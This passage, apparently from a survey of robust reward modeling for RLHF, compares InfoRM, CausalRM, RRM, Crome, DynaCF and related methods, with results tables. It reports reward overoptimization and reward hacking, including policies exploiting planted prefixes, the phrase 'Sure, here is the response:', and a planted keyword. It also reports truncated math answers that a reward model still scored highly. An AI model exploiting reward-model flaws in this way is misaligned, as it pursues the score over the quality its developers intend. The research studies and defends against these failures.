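Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, keep the reward model but replace the CSI and add a penalty during PPO. The new index and the penalty both use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction. A shift of 1 counts as 10 standard deviations in a direction where those responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as only half of one where it is 2. In their comparison, overoptimized and normal responses overlapped heavily under the straight-line distance used in the CSI but were clearly separated under the Mahalanobis distance.

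The new index is the proportion of responses so far from the starting model's that they would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The new penalty, IBL, changes what PPO maximizes to

score − γ × Mahalanobis distance

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual KL penalty discourages the policy from changing the probabilities of individual words. IBL lets it change its wording freely as long as the latent vector stays in familiar territory. Miao, Ding and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a cautious form of reinforcement learning that assumes the worst about unfamiliar responses, but the proof assumes a linear reward head, and InfoRM's is not linear.

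The new tests covered four language models and weakened the case for using InfoRM alone. With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With IBL added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. Miao, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that InfoRM alone still allows some overoptimization on harmlessness prompts. Their paper repeats the 2024 win rates, to within 0.2 points, as results from an easier setting with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts.

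The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on the model. It was 6.2 points with Llama 2, the model used for the 2024 figure, but 2.5 with Mistral, 1.4 with Llama 3 and 0.6 with Qwen2.5. On RM-Bench, InfoRM raised overall accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.2 points, though the balance between easy and hard pairs may have shifted more than the overall figure shows, as it did with Hong and colleagues' penalty.

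### CausalRM's comparison

The most revealing outside test of InfoRM is in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CausalRM, extends InfoRM by splitting the latent vector into a 128-dimensional "causal" part, which determines the score, and a 512-dimensional "non-causal" part, which is meant to absorb features such as length. A decoder has to reconstruct the hidden state from both parts, which keeps information from being lost. A second reward head is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

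This design does not fully solve InfoRM's central problem. A spurious feature that predicts the labels would help the second head, so training pushes it out of the non-causal part, and it may end up in the causal part instead. Yang, Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are recoverable, but only if the spurious features vary across several environments while the causal part stays the same. The training loss does not enforce that condition.

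They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM, and with GoalRM, an earlier method that trains the hidden state to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. The table gives percentages, except for the accuracy lost to the prefix, which is in percentage points. The first three result columns and the last are for mathematics, and the prefix test used dialogue.

| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Policy's accuracy after PPO, in-distribution | Policy's accuracy after PPO, out-of-distribution | Accuracy lost to a planted prefix | Cases where the score fell after a correct answer was made wrong |
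|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 11.4 | 65.0 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 | 88.5 | 8.9 | 70.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 4.0 | 29.1 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 1.7 | 86.1 |

The prefix was the opening phrase that Liu and colleagues had planted. Yang, Yang and colleagues added it to 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected training responses, and to 30% of each kind in the test data. When only one response in a training pair had the prefix, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. This is far above the 66% threshold, so a bottleneck should keep the cue.

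InfoRM still relied on the prefix to some extent. A model that always followed the prefix when only one test response had it would lose about 9 points. The ordinary model lost 11.4, so it had learned to follow the prefix almost completely, while InfoRM lost a little under half of those 9 points. InfoRM's accuracy in this test was 66.8%, about the same as the 66.7% and 67.1% of two methods that require knowing the spurious feature in advance. The penalty seems to have limited how much the prefix could influence the score, even though the prefix was worth encoding.

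The mathematics results were much worse. Before PPO, the policy answered 66.9% of the in-distribution problems correctly. PPO with an ordinary reward model raised this slightly, to 67.8%, but PPO with InfoRM cut it to 48.0%. On MATH, the harder of the two in-distribution sets, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 24.9%. Yang, Yang and colleagues traced the drop largely to formatting, because the policy increasingly wrote truncated solutions without the boxed final answer that the grader checks. The policy could therefore solve more than 48.0% of the problems, but the reward model still failed, because it gave high scores to solutions with no final answer.

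The last column suggests why. Yang, Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one, then scored them again. InfoRM's score fell in 29.1% of cases, less than half as often as the ordinary model's. When they corrected a wrong answer instead, InfoRM's score rose in only 27.6% of cases. Since the average change was in the right direction both times, InfoRM's score probably barely changed after most edits. The bottleneck apparently discarded much of the information about the final answer. InfoRM's accuracy on preference pairs was only 1.8 points below the ordinary model's, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

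These InfoRM results come from the CausalRM paper, which proposes a rival method, and the setting of β may have put InfoRM at a disadvantage. The paper used the recommended β of 0.1, which Miao and colleagues had chosen on dialogue data, while CausalRM's own penalty had a weight of 0.001. In the paper's tests on mathematics, CausalRM's accuracy began to fall when the weight on its causal part reached 0.01, a tenth of the value used for InfoRM. A smaller β might have prevented the collapse. The ablation does not show how much of CausalRM's advantage comes from splitting the latent vector and how much from compressing it less, because the row for CausalRM without the split repeats InfoRM's figures exactly.

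InfoRM did better on dialogue. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the CausalRM policy won 45.5% of in-distribution comparisons against the InfoRM policy and lost 16.9%. Against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, it won 54.8% and lost 12.1%. The InfoRM policy was also the stronger opponent with Kimi-k2.5 as the judge, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 the two opponents were about equally easy to beat.

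## Adding recombined and rewritten responses to the preference data (RRM and its successors)

InfoRM keeps any feature that predicts the labels well enough, even a spurious one. RRM (robust reward model) changes the training data so that spurious features predict the labels less well. Liu and colleagues add new pairs built entirely from responses already in the dataset, so the method needs no extra human judgments.

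### The causal graph

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which. The prompt and the two responses determine a quality signal, which is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact signal, such as the difference in length or formatting. An arrow runs from the quality signal to the preference label. The data doesn't establish whether another arrow runs from the artifact signal to the label, but a good reward model should behave as if there is none.

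Ordinary preference pairs cannot separate the effects of quality and formatting, because both responses always answer the prompt they appear with. The dataset never shows the same two responses under a different prompt, which would remove the difference in quality but not in formatting.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that a DPO policy relies on a spurious feature either because the feature directly predicts the winner or because it correlates with real quality and partly predicts the winner as a result. Both causes depend on the source of the pairs, not their number, so adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

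### The recipe

RRM adds the missing comparisons in five steps.

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each example gets two random partners. There are now six responses: two written for the example's own prompt (on-topic) and four written for other prompts (off-topic).
2. Pair each on-topic response with each off-topic one and label the on-topic response as the winner. This gives 8 new pairs.
3. Pair the off-topic responses with each other and label each pair a tie. This gives 6 more.
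4. Train an ordinary reward model on the original data and have it judge a random half of the new pairs. Keep a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.
5. Train the final reward model on the original pairs and the surviving new ones.

From 700,000 original pairs, the recipe produces 9.8 million new ones, scores 4.9 million of them and keeps about 1.7 million, which brings the training set to 2.4 million examples. Liu and colleagues used a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and predicts which is better, but the same data can train a model that scores each response separately.

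The filter drops a pair whose on-topic winner already gets a probability of 0.9 from the first model, and keeps one whose winner gets 0.7. The discarded pairs would have changed the model little, because the loss has only a small gradient on pairs that the model already predicts well. Moya and colleagues derive a similar rule for ties. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores the two responses equally, and under their assumptions the most useful ties, on average, are those with the largest score gaps. They also note that RRM keeps many pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

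### How far the added pairs dilute a cue

Suppose that 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones contain bold type, the same proportions as for the planted prefix in the CausalRM test. Only the chosen response contains bold type in 64% of the original pairs, and only the rejected one does in 4%. When exactly one response in a pair contains bold type, it is therefore again the chosen one 94% of the time.

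In the 8 on-topic/off-topic pairs, the winners are one chosen and one rejected response, and the losers from each partner are also one chosen and one rejected response. Winners and losers are therefore equally likely to be bold. On average, only the winner is bold in 2 of the 8 pairs and only the loser in another 2. Adding the original pair raises these averages to 2.64 and 2.04, so when only one response is bold, it now wins about 56% of the time, or 54% if the 6 ties count as half a win for each side.

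This calculation leaves out the filter, which probably weakens the cue further. A first model that scores bold type highly will mostly misjudge pairs in which only the off-topic response is bold, and those are the pairs the filter keeps. The length figures fit this explanation, since chosen responses were longer than rejected ones on average in the original data but shorter in the augmented data.

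The cue remains in the original pairs, however. The bold response still wins in 94% of those that differ in bold type, and a model can recognize these pairs because both responses are on topic. A model could give 0 to any off-topic response, 10 to a plain on-topic one and 13 to a bold on-topic one. It would rank every on-topic response above every off-topic one, score all the ties correctly and still favor bold type in the original pairs. When a policy writes on-topic answers, this model would reward it for using bold type.

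Liu and colleagues nevertheless prove that no arrow runs from the artifact to the label once the augmented pairs are in the training data. Their proof uses two conditions. The artifact must add no information about the label once we know both responses, and it must add none once we know the quality signal. The first condition is nearly trivial, because the responses determine the artifact whichever graph is correct. The second holds for the added pairs but not for the original ones, which remain in the training set. The proof therefore does not rule out the bold-type model above, and only experiments can show whether training avoids such a solution.

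### When the rejected response is a bad answer

In four of the eight on-topic/off-topic pairs, the winner is a rejected response. Liu and colleagues assume that such a response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This assumption is reasonable when the rejected answer is just duller than the chosen one, but it fails when the rejected answer is dangerous, because the new pairs then rank it above a harmless answer to another question. The ties can also pair a safe response with an unsafe one, which trains the model to score them equally. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest filtering the new pairs with a separate safety model.

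Refusals cause a related problem, because the recipe labels a refusal borrowed from another example as the loser even though it may be the best available answer to a harmful prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. Its method tries to reconstruct the prompt from the response and uses the error to measure how far the response strays from the prompt. Safe refusals can look off-topic by this measure, so the method switches it off for pairs where the chosen response scores much worse than the rejected one. The chosen response also scored better than the rejected one only about half the time, which shows that being on topic has little to do with which of two real answers is better.

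### Results with Gemma 2

With Gemma-2-9b-it, RRM raised the RewardBench average from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it got worse. The added pairs may be part of the cause, since they train the model to prefer on-topic responses, and a wrong solution is as on-topic as a right one. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average rose by only 1.2 points.

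The gains were larger when the reward model selected the training pairs for a DPO policy. The table compares RRM with ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate heads for length and quality and keeps the quality score uncorrelated with length. Win rates are percentages against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
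|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM's plain win rate rose by only 2 points, so most of its 19-point gain in length-controlled win rate came from writing shorter answers of similar appeal. ODIN, which targets only length, gained 15 points on the same measure. Unlike ODIN, RRM did not lower the plain win rate and did not require anyone to identify length as a spurious feature in advance. Removing the ties lowered RRM's AlpacaEval score by less than a point and slightly improved its MT-Bench score.

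In the test with the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:", best-of-n sampling selected responses containing the phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary model. A planted emoji gave the same result. The dilution arithmetic predicts this improvement. Liu and colleagues planted the phrase only in chosen responses, so it almost always marked the winner in the original pairs. With the 8 added pairs, it would mark the winner only 56% of the time.

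### Rewriting answers along the attributes that matter (Crome)

RRM's off-topic responses are easy to reject, so a reward model learns little from them about the finer differences between two real answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) creates harder pairs by having a language model rewrite responses. Its method, Crome, first asks the language model which attributes matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness. The language model then improves a poor answer or worsens a good one on a single attribute, changing as little else as possible. Crome labels whichever version is stronger on that attribute as the better response.

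Rewriting can change style as well as substance, since a more accurate answer is often longer. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers, including rewritten ones, under an unrelated question and labels them ties. As with RRM's ties, a model can fit these and still reward length, as long as it does so only when an answer is on topic. The on-topic rewritten pairs help prevent this. For example, when the language model makes an answer more concise, the better answer in the pair is the shorter one.

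Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise models on UltraFeedback, one of the sources in RRM's original training mix, and reran RRM on the same data. The table gives percentages. reWordBench changes the wording or layout of test examples without changing their meaning. The concise-answer test uses RewardBench pairs whose correct response is at least 100 tokens (word pieces) shorter than the incorrect one.

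| Reward model | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | RewardBench safety | reWordBench | Concise answers | DPO length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 52.4 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 56.2 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 83.2 | 59.9 |

Crome was the least accurate of the three on new pairs from the training source but had the highest overall accuracy everywhere else. But with models that score each response separately, RRM did better on hard chat, 69.2% to 65.8%. On the harder RewardBench 2, Crome's overall lead was only 1.6 points.

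RRM did worse in this rerun than in the original paper. It raised the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate by 4 points instead of 19, and the policy wrote slightly longer answers than the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The two experiments used different training data, so RRM's effect on length seems to depend on the dataset. Safety accuracy also fell by nearly 3 points, which would be expected if some of the rejected responses were unsafe.

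Crome outperforms Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that does its rewriting. Gemini scored only 85.0% on RewardBench when Srivastava and colleagues used it directly as a judge, so Crome's advantage comes from more than copying Gemini's judgments. The choice of rewriter still matters, because using the weaker Gemma 3 27B lowered Crome's score to 85.2% and cut its lead over RRM by about half. The rewriting cost roughly $120, compared with $300 to train RRM. Giving RRM 50% more data did not raise its RewardBench score.

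The rewritten pairs accounted for most of Crome's lead over RRM. Without ties, Crome beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench and 9.2 on reWordBench. Adding ties increased the lead to 5.4 points on RewardBench but reduced it to 8.1 on reWordBench.

### Correcting biases that developers can name

Other methods rewrite responses to target particular biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward model to prefer the unchanged chosen response. On test pairs that differed mainly in the targeted feature, the model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Its RewardBench score hardly changed.

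The model's disagreement with people fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.8 and 17.1 points, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original model had favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, which teaches the model to penalize the feature, whereas a tie would teach the model to ignore it.

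Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) concentrate on length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They had a language model write versions of each response with the same content but a different length, and versions with the same length but worse content. If changing only the length usually reversed a small reward model's preference, they treated the original preference as length bias and trained on the reversed one. They also trained the model to prefer each original response to its degraded version of the same length.

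This raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter response. The model no longer systematically chose the longer response, but its accuracy on these pairs was still close to chance, as was its RewardBench average of 50.6%. Even so, a PPO policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the original reward model. The reversed labels are a weak point because they come from a reward model's change of preference and no person has checked them.

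*DynaCF* (June 2026) adds no pairs at all. It uses fixed rules to make versions of the chosen response with plainer formatting, tone or wording, then measures how much the score gap changes and how often the preference flips. These two measurements add up to a sensitivity score s, and the pair's loss gets a weight of

max(0.1, 1 − s)

so a pair with a sensitivity of 0.6 counts for 0.4 of a normal pair. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on easy pairs barely moved, from 91.3% to 91.1%. This is a better result than exchanging easy pairs for hard ones, as Hong and colleagues' penalty did, although the models and training data were different.

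When DynaCF computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs dropped to 38.5%, below the ordinary model's. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity does little to predict which pairs will later encourage them. DynaCF also depends on rules that cover only certain kinds of surface change, and it tests only the chosen response.

### A keyword that accompanies better answers

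The hardest test for these methods is a spurious feature that appears mostly in good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the chosen response contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected response did. GPT-4.1 was not biased toward the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content.

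Before PPO, 19% of the policy's responses contained the keyword. PPO with an ordinary reward model raised this to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with InfoRM, RRM and WARM. The win rates below compare each policy with its starting version, so 0.5 means no improvement.

| Reward model | Highest keyword rate under PPO | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |
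| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | 1.0 | above 0.9 |

InfoRM and RRM limited the keyword rate, but they also lost most of the improvement in quality. Their lower keyword rates may therefore only reflect less progress during PPO. Under best-of-n sampling, where every reward model chose from the same policy's answers, all three reward models increased the keyword rate almost equally.

The policy causes part of the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Best-of-n sampling still increased the keyword rate, because this policy's good answers usually contained the keyword. To isolate the reward model's effect, they used reward models trained on the biased pairs to train two other policies, in which the keyword was not associated with answer quality. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from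 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The reward model therefore spreads the bias by itself, though much less strongly.

Neither InfoRM nor RRM is given the information needed to separate the keyword from quality. When only one response in a pair has the keyword, that response wins 99.7% of the time, so the keyword is predictive enough for InfoRM to keep in its compressed representation. RRM's new pairs balance the keyword between winners and losers, but each contains at least one off-topic response, so they don't show how to compare two on-topic answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters when using a reward model to steer a policy.

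To separate the two, a reward model needs on-topic pairs in which the better answer lacks the keyword, or in which both answers have it and differ only in quality. Rewriting could supply such pairs. For example, making a good answer less accurate can leave the keyword in both versions. Hahm and colleagues did not include Crome in their comparison, so whether rewriting would work here remains untested.
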